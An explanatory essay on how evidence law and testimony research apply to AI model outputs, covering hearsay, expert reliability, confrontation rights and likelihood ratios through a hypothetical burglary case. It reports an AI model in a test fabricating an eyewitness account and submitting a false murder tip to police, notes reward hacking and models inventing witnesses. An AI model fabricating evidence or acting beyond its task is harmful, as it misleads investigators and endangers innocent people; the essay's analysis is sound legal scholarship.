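# Treating AI Model Outputs as Testimony: What Evidence Law and Eyewitness Research Can and Cannot Offer

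## How courts test a person's word, and how a language model produces an answer

Evidence law is the set of rules on what a court may hear and how it may use what it hears. Much of it concerns testimony, where one person asks others to take their word for something. Psychologists have studied how reliable such testimony is by staging events in front of people and counting how often they report them correctly. Both fields developed around human sources. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce statements of fact too, and police officers and lawyers have begun to act on them.

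*Model* here means a large language model, including one that works as an agent by using tools such as a web browser. An *assertion* is a model output that someone relies on as true, whether or not the model believes it or intends anything by it. An *overseer* is a person or organisation outside court that must decide whether to act on a model's assertion.

Suppose someone burgles a shop to which five people hold keys. A detective pastes the case file into a chatbot, including the witness statements, the staff rota and the alarm company's log, and asks who did it. The answer names the night manager. At the trial, the detective testifies to this before the jury.

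The example is invented, but similar events have happened. *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (Thorne, 2024) describes an AI that named a journalist as the culprit in cases he had only reported on. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The tip contained a made-up eyewitness account, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

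### Four dangers and three safeguards

If a neighbour, rather than the detective, testifies that she saw the night manager at the back door, a juror can rely on her testimony only if several conditions hold. The neighbour must mean what the juror takes her to mean, believe what she says, remember that night accurately, and have seen correctly in the first place. Evidence scholars call the corresponding failures ambiguity, insincerity, faulty memory and faulty perception, and refer to them together as the *testimonial dangers*.

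In *Machine Testimony*, the law professor Andrea Roth uses the more common name, "hearsay dangers", but points out that it is misleading because anything a person says, in court or out, can have the same weaknesses. She proposes a separate list of "black box dangers" for machines.

Courts in the common-law tradition have relied on three safeguards against the testimonial dangers. The witness takes an oath or makes an affirmation, and the law punishes a deliberate lie under oath as perjury. This safeguard mainly addresses insincerity. The witness also appears in person before the fact-finder (the jury or, where there is none, the judge). Jurors can watch her hesitate, and if she accuses someone, she has to do it in front of him.

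The other side's lawyer then cross-examines her, a safeguard that can address all four dangers. How far away was she, and was the street lamp working? When did she first tell anyone, and had the police already shown her a photograph? Did the manager once sack her brother? Did "at the back door" mean that he was opening it, or only that he was standing near it? Questioning meant to lower a witness's credibility by exposing a bias or an inconsistent earlier story is called *impeachment*. Roth doubts that the courtroom safeguards are always the best test of a person's word, but they are the ones the rules of evidence assume.

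In the burglary trial, these tests apply only to the detective. He has sworn the oath, and the jurors can watch him. The defence lawyer can ask what he pasted in, what he left out, how he worded the question and how many times he asked it, but none of those questions tests how the model came to produce the manager's name rather than the cleaner's. Roth sees the same problem with human experts who testify only to pass on a machine's result, because their presence can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while the actual source goes largely unexamined.

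The oath can even make matters worse for the person who swears it. If a police officer signs a report drafted by a program and then swears to it, the program's mistakes become the officer's own false testimony. Criminal Legal News reports a September 2024 memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, about Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. One draft placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. The prosecutor's office warned of "devastating" consequences if an officer testified to such an error.

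The detective in the example is candid, but another article in Criminal Legal News describes how an AI tool might read a blurred number plate and the police report might then mention only a "review of surveillance footage" and the ordinary investigation that followed. A defence lawyer who does not know that an AI tool read the plate has no reason to ask about the tool.

### Admissibility and weight

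Two separate decisions determine how the detective's sentence can affect the verdict. The judge decides its *admissibility*, which is whether the jury may hear it at all. If it is admitted, the jury decides its *weight*, which is how much it counts. The jury may give admitted evidence almost no weight, and the judge may exclude quite informative evidence because the risk of misleading the jury is too great or because nobody can test it properly.

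Three bodies of rules matter most for whether a model's output gets in:

- *Hearsay* is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered there to prove that what it says is true. If the neighbour tells her sister about the manager and only the sister testifies, the neighbour's account is hearsay, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. US federal rules count only a person as a *declarant*, the maker of a statement. Courts have therefore generally let breathalyser and GPS readings past the hearsay rule, and Pace University notes that chatbots have made that treatment controversial.
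- *Expert evidence* is opinion from a witness with special knowledge, on matters that jurors could not work out for themselves. US federal courts require it to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied; this *expert reliability test* comes from the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision and Federal Rule of Evidence 702.
- *Authentication* is proof that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. For the detective's printout, it would be enough to show that this chatbot produced this text on that day. The text could still be false from beginning to end.

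An overseer has no judge to screen evidence, and so must decide both whether to admit it and how much weight to give it. The King County prosecutors made a rule of admissibility for themselves when they decided, for the time being, to accept no police narrative written with AI assistance, whatever the quality of the individual report. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that in 2026 an Arizona judge did not find probable cause and released a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to formulate the report. That decision looks more like a judgment of weight, because probable cause depends on whether the evidence is enough to justify an arrest.

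A blanket rule excluding reports is easy to apply, but it loses the good ones along with the bad. Weighing each report keeps the good ones, but the person weighing them has to know something about how the source works.

### From a prompt to an answer

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, at each point in an enormous collection of text. The model gives every possible token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over the whole collection stores a great deal of information about the world in those numbers, because facts help to predict text. It also stores errors and clichés from the text, and no step in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

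Criminal Legal News compares a language model to "an infinite Magic 8 Ball" rather than an encyclopedia. The comparison is right in that the model has no stored page to look up and calculates each response afresh. It is otherwise unfair, because a model's answer, unlike the toy's, depends closely on the question, often too closely.

The next stage, *post-training*, turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, which people or automatic checks score. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) describes this kind of learning from rewards as trial and error: the system receives rewards or penalties for what it does, but no hints about how to do well, and training pushes it towards the highest total.

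It also ties the model's behaviour to what the scorer could see. A true answer scores higher than a false one when the scorer can check it, but otherwise a false answer that looks right may score just as high. Developers test for this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists, among its safety evaluations, the model's tendency to "reward hack", that is, to find shortcuts to completing tests.

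When someone uses the model, it produces an answer from the numbers set during training and from the *context*, the text it is given: the developer's instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the question itself. Many models also take images. The chatbot in the burglary case has only the file as information about that night. A human witness's account starts from a memory trace, the lasting change that an experience leaves in a person. The model had no such experience, and what it has in place of a memory trace is both a philosophical and an engineering question.

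Small changes to the context can change a language model's answer a great deal, and when the context contains little information, the model has a lot to fill in. Fortune (2025) reported that a US federal judge, Sara Ellis, described body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from one brief sentence of description and several images. Any detail in such a narrative that was in neither the sentence nor the images must have come from patterns the model learned in training.

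The instructions given to a model shape its answer as much as the facts do. In an English case, *R v Gibson*, a police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, the document in which a victim tells the sentencing court about the harm done. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes his instructions, which asked for a text that "meets the higher harm category for sentencing" and would make a judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said in the interview, but the officer had decided beforehand how grave it should sound.

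The last step is *sampling*. The software draws one token according to the probabilities in the model's table, adds it to the context, and has the model compute a new table for the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer has reached the words "the likeliest culprit is the", and the model gives "night manager" 60%, "cleaner" 30% and "owner" 10%. If the detective asks twice in fresh conversations, the chance that both answers name the same person is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, so the two answers are more likely to disagree than agree.

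A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Halving it from its standard value squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which turns 60, 30 and 10 percent into roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. At zero the software takes the most likely token every time, so it names the manager on practically every run. That consistency gives the detective no more information about the burglary than before.

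Grimm and colleagues distinguish *validity*, which is how accurately a system does what its makers designed it to do, from *reliability*, which is how consistently it gives similar results in similar circumstances. Lowering a language model's temperature improves only its reliability.

### Four kinds of assertion

Suppose the chatbot's full answer contains four sentences. It states that locks like the one on the back door show no damage when opened with a key. It states that the rota has the manager on site until two in the morning. It reports that the model opened all forty witness statements and compared each with the alarm log. Finally, it reports that the model ruled out the cleaner because her account was consistent, and that the model is highly confident. These sentences look alike but rest on quite different things, so an overseer should distinguish between them before believing any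 of them.

The sentence about locks is an *answer from training*. It most resembles the word of a well-read person who answers from general knowledge and cannot recall where they read it. Such a person is often right, and is most likely to be wrong about subjects they have read little about or things that often appeared together in their reading. An AI probably took the reporter for a criminal because his name appeared next to those crimes in many articles. Answers from training can also become outdated, since a later correction can reach the model only through new training or through the context, for instance by a web search. Even then, the correction may not change the model's answer. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and got misinformation both before and after publishing their corrections.

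The rota example shows an *answer from documents in the context*. Here the model resembles a clerk who summarises a file. The great advantage is that anyone can check the summary against the file, but the clerk can still misread it. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes one such error in Heber City, Utah. An officer's body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the department's report-writing program produced a report stating that the officer had turned into a frog. The words were in the recording, but the program misidentified who was speaking and what they were speaking about.

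That mistake was harmless because nobody could believe it. A plausible one is harder to catch, and a reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether a sentence came from the file or from training. According to New Mexico's highest court, a defence lawyer in a murder appeal filed a brief with police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented (KSL, *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*). He said he had used it to summarise the trial proceedings (The News International, *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal*, 2026). A reader would have taken the result for a clerk's summary.

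The claim to have opened and compared forty statements is an *agent's report of what it did*. It most resembles an employee's account of their own work. It is also the closest of the four kinds to eyewitness testimony, because there was an event and the model took part in it. An employer often has only the employee's word, but software usually logs an agent's actions as they happen, so the overseer can compare the report with the log.

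Somebody has to read the log, though. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the false Philadelphia tip was submitted on July 18 and that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, ten weeks later. The tip belongs in a different category from the log. The form of an assertion is a poor guide to its kind, since the tip had the form of an eyewitness report but was not based on any event the model had taken part in.

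Finally, the remarks about ruling out the cleaner and being highly confident are a *model's report about its own reasoning or states*. The closest human equivalent is a person explaining their motives or describing a feeling. Courts hear such evidence constantly, although nobody else can observe the motive or feeling directly. Listeners rely on their own experience of roughly how motives and feelings connect with behaviour, but they can't rely on that experience to judge a model. A model generates the reasons for its answer by the same process of prediction and sampling as the answer itself, and those reasons may or may not describe the computation that produced the name. Stated confidence is the easiest part to test, because an overseer can collect many answers given with "90% confidence" and count how many were right. The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called *calibration*.

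### Putting a number on weight

Weight can sound like a matter of feel, but there is a standard way to measure it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the source makes an assertion if it is true, divided by the probability that the source makes the same assertion if it is false. To use it, start with the odds that the claim was true before the source spoke, and multiply:

odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds before

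Suppose a source asserts X in 90% of the cases where X is true and in 10% of the cases where X is false. The ratio of these rates is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the burglary, five people hold keys, so the chance that the manager did it is, say, 20% before we consider the chatbot's answer. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

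The same calculation is easier to follow with whole cases. In 1,000 such burglaries, the manager is guilty in 200, and the source accuses him in 180 of those. He is innocent in the other 800, and the source accuses him in 80 of those. Nearly a third of the 260 accusations are therefore wrong, even though many people would call the source "90% accurate".

The starting odds matter a great deal. If the detective had no list of keyholders and the manager were one of a thousand people who might have done it, the same ratio of 9 would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 0.9%. Any tool that picks one person out of a large pool has this problem, including facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but we can't tell from that count alone how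 many came from treating a weak match as a strong one.

People forget the lower half of the fraction. Suppose the detective had typed that he suspected the night manager and asked whether he was right, and suppose the model agrees with such suggestions 90% of the time, whoever did it. It would name the manager in 90% of cases if he were guilty and just as often if he were innocent, so the ratio is 1 and the 20% stays at 20%. The officer's instructions in *Gibson* had much the same effect on one point. A model told to reach the higher harm category will tend to describe grave harm whether the harm was grave or moderate, so its wording is very weak evidence that the harm was grave.

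Courts have been reluctant to let jurors use this arithmetic. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal disapproved of inviting jurors to apply the formula. An overseer is free to use it, but the two percentages are hard to get. For the detective's chatbot, someone would have to run it on many closed burglary files in which the culprit is known, using the detective's wording of the question, and count the innocent people it named as carefully as the guilty ones. The resulting figure would hold for that model on that kind of file, but not for the same model's report of how many statements it had opened.

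## Legal argument: whether a model's statement is hearsay

Nobody at the burglary trial has a likelihood ratio for the chatbot, so the defence lawyer will want to stop the detective from repeating its answer. The obvious objection is hearsay. It would very probably succeed if the neighbour had made the accusation, but it would probably fail for the chatbot in a US federal court, because the hearsay rule covers only statements made by people.

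### A pin on a map

Federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski set out the reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case about a pin on a digital map. On a dark night in January 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he had still been on the Mexican side, waiting for instructions from a smuggler, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident.

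One agent had recorded her position with a handheld GPS device. At trial the government showed a Google Earth satellite image with a pin clearly north of the border, labelled with the same coordinates. The defence lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates correctly, but not how the pin got there, because she had not made it. No other witness explained how it got there.

Kozinski reasoned that a bare satellite image, like a photograph, asserts nothing, but a labelled pin does, just as a "Starbucks" label on a map asserts that there is coffee at that spot. If a person had placed the pin by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure". So the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves, got an identical pin, and concluded that the program had placed the one in evidence. The pin was therefore not hearsay,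 because Federal Rule of Evidence 801(a) defines a statement as a *person's* assertion and no person had worked out where the pin should go. Five other federal appeals courts had already held that machine statements are not hearsay.

The drafters who wrote "person" into the rule almost certainly didn't have software in mind. Roth suspects that they were worried about bloodhounds. If a dog could be a declarant, courts might have to exclude evidence that it had tracked a scent.

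Kozinski accepted that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them, but he left those problems to authentication, where an opponent can demand proof that a process gives accurate results. Lizarraga-Tirado had not raised that objection, so nobody had to prove that Google Earth was accurate. Roth thinks authentication is a weak substitute. The provision about accurate results dates from a 1968 proposal on computerised business records. It offers one way to authenticate an item but does not require accuracy in general.

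The pin is also an easier case than the chatbot. Anyone who types in the same coordinates gets the same pin, but if a judge typed in the detective's question, the chatbot might name the cleaner instead of the night manager. And the person who typed the coordinates had, in Kozinski's words, "no role in figuring out where the tack will be placed", whereas someone who writes a prompt can do a lot to shape the answer. If the detective had asked for a paragraph explaining why the night manager was guilty, the accusation would be largely his own, and a court could reasonably treat it as closer to the pin placed by hand.

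### Credibility without hearsay

Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay under the present definition, but she denies that this makes it like a knife or a footprint, which jurors can examine for themselves. Her test is whether the evidence has value only if the machine is credible. An email fails the test because the machine only carries the sender's words. A magnifying glass fails because it is a tool through which a human expert looks. A printout also fails if a party offers it only to show that the printer had toner, since the content of the text is then irrelevant. But a surveillance photograph, a thermometer reading, a DNA program's match statistic and the name of the night manager all depend on the machine's credibility. Even a machine as simple as a pendulum clock is a source in Roth's sense if someone relies on it for the time.

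Some outputs are hard to classify. Automatic transcription relays a speaker's words, but it can also get them wrong, for instance when the speaker has a heavy accent. The same is true of a language model's summary of a witness interview, which leaves much more room for error.

Roth replaces the four testimonial dangers with three black box dangers for machines whose credibility matters. The first is *falsehood by design*, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A machine may also learn to mislead while pursuing a goal its makers gave it. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to the food.

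*Inarticulateness* covers output that misleads even though the machine's analysis is correct. Roth imagines IBM's Watson reporting that someone "most likely" died of a particular condition to jurors who don't know how much doubt those words allow. The chatbot's "likeliest culprit" has the same fault. Finally, *analytical error* covers cases where the machine gets the facts wrong. If a police officer tests a driver's breath too soon after the driver has vomited, the device may register alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from deep in the lungs.

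A common objection to this scheme is that the programmer is the real declarant. Roth replies that a programmer who builds a machine to report events has not witnessed those events and often can't predict the reports. Cross-examining a model's developers about the burglary would be futile for the same reason. Another common objection is that machines don't think, so it is confused to talk about their credibility. Roth considers whether machines think irrelevant, because the purpose of testing a source is to help jurors reach correct conclusions, and a source that doesn't think can mislead them as badly as one that does.

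Her first safeguards apply before anyone goes to court and govern how people design and operate a machine. California technicians must watch a suspect for fifteen minutes before a breath test. In New Jersey, an expert who reviewed the code of a breath-testing device counted 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. The state's supreme court still allowed the results but ordered changes to the program.

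Roth also proposes giving the opponent access before trial, which might include inspecting the source code where necessary, trying different inputs, and seeing what the machine produced on earlier runs. Her analogy is a party who photographs an accident scene from several angles and shows the jury only the most helpful picture; the opponent should get the other pictures too. Of her proposals, this one would help the night manager most, because his lawyer could learn that the detective had asked six times and that the first four answers named somebody else.

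Roth would also apply a reliability test to machine "experts", let opponents impeach a machine at trial with its inconsistent outputs or its makers' bias, and have judges warn jurors about known weaknesses. She suggests requiring corroboration for some machines, and a murder case shows why. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Analysts could not tell whether a DNA mixture from under the boy's fingernail included the suspect's DNA, and a program called TrueAllele produced no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the data run through another program, STRmix, which calculated that the suspect was 300,000 times more likely than a random person to have contributed. The judge excluded that result because the laboratory that produced the data had not done the required validation, and the trial ended in an acquittal. Courts in many places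 had accepted both programs as reliable. Roth argues that the case would have ended before trial if the law had required a second program to agree.

She stops short of a general ban on risky machine evidence, for several reasons:

- The hearsay rule is built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, so it would be hard to adapt to machines.
- Courts turned to machines largely because of human frailty, so a broad exclusion makes less sense for them than for people.
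- Scholars already criticise the hearsay rule for discarding relevant evidence on little empirical basis.
- Nobody has a good way to draft the ban. A rule against complex or opaque machines would exclude Google Earth, which is both and is usually right.

Her second reason is weaker for language models than for the machines she had in mind. A breath tester replaced an officer's impression of whether a driver seemed drunk. A chatbot used to read a case file has learned from human writing and responds to the detective's wording, so it may bring back some of the human frailty that the breath tester avoided.

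### Testing the process instead of the witness

*Beyond the Witness* (Cheng and Nunn, 2019) criticizes the law's attachment to witnesses in general. If a chair made by a craftsman collapses, it makes sense to question the craftsman, who chose the wood and cut the joints. If the chair came off a production line, the worker on duty that day knows little of use, and a court should examine the design, the quality checks and the company's policies.

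Cheng and Nunn argue that much modern evidence is the product of a standardized process. A camera makes every picture in the same way, yet trial lawyers routinely have a witness confirm that a photograph is a fair and accurate representation, as if it were a sketch illustrating the testimony. An expert may read a scientific article aloud to the jury, but the jurors may not take the article away as an exhibit, even though the article is what went through peer review. A laboratory technician who has followed a standard procedure testifies only as a proxy for that procedure. Cheng and Nunn would give litigants wider powers to obtain and test the process, and would reshape hearsay and the right of confrontation to match.

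Business records are the closest thing to process evidence that the hearsay rule already recognises, but Cheng is not satisfied with them either. Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019) gives his example of a shop receipt, which courts accept without calling the cashier to testify. This is sensible, but it leaves the other side with no equivalent of cross-examination.

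Roth's reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, welcomes the proposed tools but rejects the division between persons and processes. A DNA analyst follows a protocol and sometimes overrides it. A dog's alert to a fire-starting chemical reflects its training, its own judgment and perhaps an unconscious cue from its handler. Even an eyewitness's choice from a set of photographs depends partly on how the police arranged them. Roth would therefore ask the same question about all evidence: what else do jurors need to know to judge its worth? Jurors should have error rates wherever those would help, whether the source is a machine or a perfume tester.

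The case of language models supports Roth's side of this argument. The detective's answer came from a process that was standard in the sense that millions of people use the same software. But the answer also depended on the file he assembled and the question he wrote, and a test of the software alone would miss both. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that the claims of absent human declarants, and even of some witnesses who appear in court, also escape serious scrutiny because the law relies so heavily on cross-examination.

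### Bellin's proposal

In October 2026 another law professor, Jeffrey Bellin, proposed bringing AI into the hearsay rule after all. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's article. Bellin thinks the American rules cope well with most AI evidence, because experts who use AI tools must show that the tools are reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a witness who is not an expert, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it, which is almost exactly what the detective said.

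Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence. Courts would then treat "the chatbot said it was the manager" as they treat "the neighbour said it was the manager", and exclude it unless an exception applies. He wants courts to admit some AI statements, and argues that the exceptions are a "surprisingly well-suited" framework for sorting the good ones from the bad.

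Three outputs can test that claim, and the first is the detective's. A *business record* must be a routine record that someone with knowledge made, or supplied the information for, at about the time of the events. The chatbot's only information about the burglary came from the file. Even if the police routinely put every case through a chatbot, they would be doing so to build prosecutions, and in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because the railway had made it chiefly for litigation. The rule on *an opposing party's statements* lets one side use the other side's own words against it, but the chatbot did not speak for the night manager. That leaves the *residual exception*, for statements that have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and are more probative than anything else the party can reasonably obtain.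 Even if the accusation met the first condition, it would fail the second, because the prosecution has the rota and the alarm log and can call the forty witnesses.

A further obstacle is that the file itself contains out-of-court statements, and when one hearsay statement rests on another, each needs its own exception. The hearsay framework therefore deals well with the accusation, excluding it and leading the prosecution to the better evidence on which it is based.

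An AI agent's activity log is harder to classify. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a supplier says it never received a payment due on 3 May. The company may have both a log that ordinary software wrote automatically as each payment went out and a summary in which the agent states that it paid every supplier. Neither is currently hearsay. But Roth notes that by the mid-1990s most federal courts required a hearsay exception for every computer record, whether the computer had stored a clerk's entries or generated the information itself.

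Under Bellin's definition the summary would be hearsay, while the log might not be, since no AI composed it. If the log did count as hearsay, it would fit the business-records exception fairly well, being routine and made at the time, although a court would have to read "someone with knowledge" broadly. The summary might be just as routine, but the exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or method is untrustworthy, and a few mismatches between the summary and the log would do much to show this. The residual exception would not make the summary admissible, because the log is better evidence of the same payments. If the company kept no log, the summary could be its best evidence, but the judge would need to know how often such summaries are accurate, and the hearsay framework does not provide that figure.

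For the third output, suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer that she may return a coat within ninety days. If she sues on the promise, the chatbot's words are not hearsay under any definition, because she offers them to prove that the shop made a promise, which they do whether or not anything in them is true. If the chatbot also wrote that the warehouse had received the coat on Monday, and she offers this to prove that the coat arrived, she is relying on its truth and would turn to the rule on an opposing party's statements. The rule refers to a "person" whom the party authorised to speak, or to the party's agent or employee in the older legal sense of someone acting for another, so it may not cover a chatbot. A court could avoid this problem by treating the message as the shop's own, since the shop set up the chatbot to answer customers.

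The rule that allows a party's own statements to be used against it would extend to AI more easily than any other, because it does not depend on reliability. A party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Roth mentions a similar idea, that fairness might justify attributing a machine's output to its programmer. The rule covers only statements offered against the party, so a shop could not use it to introduce its own chatbot's statements in its favour.

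### Exceptions that assume a human mind

Many of the remaining exceptions rest on beliefs about how people behave. Courts admit an *excited utterance*, such as a bystander's shout just after a crash, on the theory that shock leaves little chance to reflect or invent. As Pace University points out, an AI system doesn't get startled. Courts admit a *dying declaration* on the belief that few people want to die having just lied, and a *statement against interest* because people seldom make false admissions that could lose them money or liberty. A model that reports having deleted a client's files risks neither money nor liberty. Courts admit patients' statements to their doctors because patients want the right treatment.

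A model can produce text in any of these forms. The false murder tip in Philadelphia read like an eyewitness's account, and a model could as easily write a breathless one. If the definition of hearsay were extended to AI output and the exceptions stayed as they are, somebody would eventually offer such a text as an excited utterance. The judge would have to explain that the exception depends on the speaker's shock rather than the wording.

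The hearsay exception for a *present sense impression*, a description of an event as it happens, assumes that the speaker has had no time to forget and little time to make anything up. When a model describes a live camera feed, the point about forgetting still has some force, but the point about invention has none, because a model generates a false sentence as fast as a true one.

Business records fall somewhere between these exceptions and the rule on an opposing party's statements. Cheng and Nunn quote the official reasons for trusting them: systematic checking, regularity that produces "habits of precision", the experience of businesses that rely on the records, and an employee's duty to be accurate. Checking and reliance can apply to an AI agent's records as well as a clerk's, provided that someone actually checks them. The duty to be accurate applies to the people who run the agent.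 Regularity is a weaker reason to trust an agent's records, because a clerk who makes the same entry every day usually gets better at it, while a model that nobody corrects can repeat the same error indefinitely.

### What follows if nobody can cross-examine the source

Five months before Bellin's proposal, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considered the hearsay rule and set it aside in one sentence. It reported that the rule probably did not apply because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the source, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee preferred to work on draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert.

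The committee's remark proves less than it seems to, because the hearsay rule applies to the statements of dead people, who cannot be cross-examined either. The lack of cross-examination is the reason to exclude a human declarant's statement unless there is some other ground for trusting it, and Bellin can argue that the same reasoning applies to AI output.

The remark is stronger as a point about what exclusion achieves. If a judge excludes the sister's account of what the neighbour saw, the prosecution can usually call the neighbour, which gives the jury better evidence. A model can't be sworn in, so if its statement is excluded, the party offering it must find an exception, hire an expert or go without the evidence. Excluding the detective's accusation is no loss, but exclusion could be a real loss to a defendant whose best evidence is an AI system's analysis of ten thousand hours of video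 and who can't afford an expert.

It may also be possible to question an AI process, though the committee suggests otherwise. In 2017, Roth foresaw that courts might want to question machines capable of answering, either in court or beforehand. She thought an oath and physical presence would add nothing, but that questioning might clear up ambiguities, test hypothetical cases and probe inconsistencies. Lawyers can now put such questions to a chatbot, but experiments are needed to determine whether the answers reveal errors or only introduce new ones.

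Bellin's proposal has a practical advantage in the burglary trial, because the judge could sustain the objection at once, without a hearing on error rates. But it has the drafting problem that Roth saw, since "artificial intelligence" lacks the clear boundary that "person" has. It is unclear whether the term would cover the Google Earth pin, a spam filter's label, or a phone's estimate of when its owner was asleep. A narrow definition limited to systems that answer in ordinary language would cover the case Bellin describes and exclude the pin, but it would also exclude facial recognition, where the danger to defendants is at least as great.

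### The right of confrontation

In a criminal case, the defence can also object under the Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution, and changing the rules of evidence cannot remove this objection. The clause, which is the subject of Coleman (2026), *Human Confrontation*, gives the accused a right "to be confronted with" the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors at a man's trial for a stabbing played a recording of his wife's statement to the police, although she did not testify. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that the clause applies to *testimonial* hearsay, which includes answers to police questioning but not a casual remark to an acquaintance. Prosecutors may generally use testimonial hearsay only if the person who made the statement is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

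Three Supreme Court cases applied the Confrontation Clause to laboratory evidence. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the prosecution relied on sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine, and the Court required the analyst to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that a colleague who had neither performed nor observed a blood-alcohol test could not testify in the analyst's place. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute analyst based his own opinion on an absent analyst's notes. The Court held that the prosecution was using the notes for their truth, because the opinion had value only if the notes were true. It left the lower court to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

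Cheng and Nunn think *Melendez-Diaz* was a mistake because the technician remembers nothing about the sample, testifying takes time away from the laboratory, and the court excludes the whole test if the technician doesn't appear. Roth defends the decision because the certificate contained both a machine's result and a chemist's sworn assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated, which could be false. She concedes that cross-examination may be a poor way to check that assurance, and would rather see the maintenance logs.

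All of these cases concern a person who stood between the machine and the court. Where there was no such person, lower courts have regularly found no right of confrontation, including for breath tests, DNA readings and red-light cameras. Kozinski concluded in one sentence that admitting the pin did not violate the clause because the pin was not hearsay. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor treated raw machine data as a question the Court had not yet decided.

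The Confrontation Clause may treat two parts of the detective's testimony differently. The first is what witnesses told the police, which is recorded in the file and is testimonial. If the detective testifies that, according to the chatbot, the cleaner saw the manager at the door, he is passing on the cleaner's statement. The defendant should still have the right to confront her, even though the statement passed through a model. The second is the chatbot's conclusion that the manager is the most likely culprit. No witness stated that conclusion, so the clause probably does not cover it under present doctrine.

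Roth argues that the Confrontation Clause should sometimes apply to machine output. The clause's framers had in mind an English practice in which justices of the peace took sworn statements in private and prosecutors used them at trial in place of the witness. The justice chose the questions and shaped the document, and the accused could challenge neither. Roth sees the same abuse in secret software that the state buys to produce accusations, which lets officials accuse someone without anybody taking responsibility. Justice Goodwin Liu of California's supreme court similarly warned in a 2012 dissent that courts might gradually recreate the old practice "through machines instead of magistrates".

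The difficulty is that *Crawford* defines testimony as a solemn declaration made to prove a fact. A model declares nothing solemnly, and Roth accepts that courts have trouble seeing a machine's output in those terms. A later Supreme Court decision, *Davis v. Washington* (2006), gives her position some support because it looked at the purpose of the *questioning*. The Court asked whether the police were dealing with an emergency or gathering evidence of past events for a prosecution. A detective who asks a chatbot who committed a burglary is plainly gathering evidence. Like the justice of the peace, he also chose both the question and the papers.

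If the Confrontation Clause did apply, Roth would read "confrontation" as a right to impeach the source effectively, by whatever means suit that source. For a machine, that might mean access to its earlier outputs, written answers about its settings, or a defence expert present during the test. Most scholars who have considered the question disagree with her and hold that only the people behind a machine can be witnesses. Bellin's amendment would not settle this, because a rule of evidence cannot change what the Constitution means. But under the amendment, courts could no longer dismiss the constitutional objection, as Kozinski did, just by observing that machine output is not hearsay.

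### Systems that rely on weighing

Other countries exclude less evidence as hearsay. England keeps a hearsay rule in criminal cases but has a separate provision for machines. As Roth explains, if a machine's representation depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. In the burglary case, the prosecution would have to prove that the contents of the detective's file were accurate, and the jury would then have little need for the chatbot's statement.

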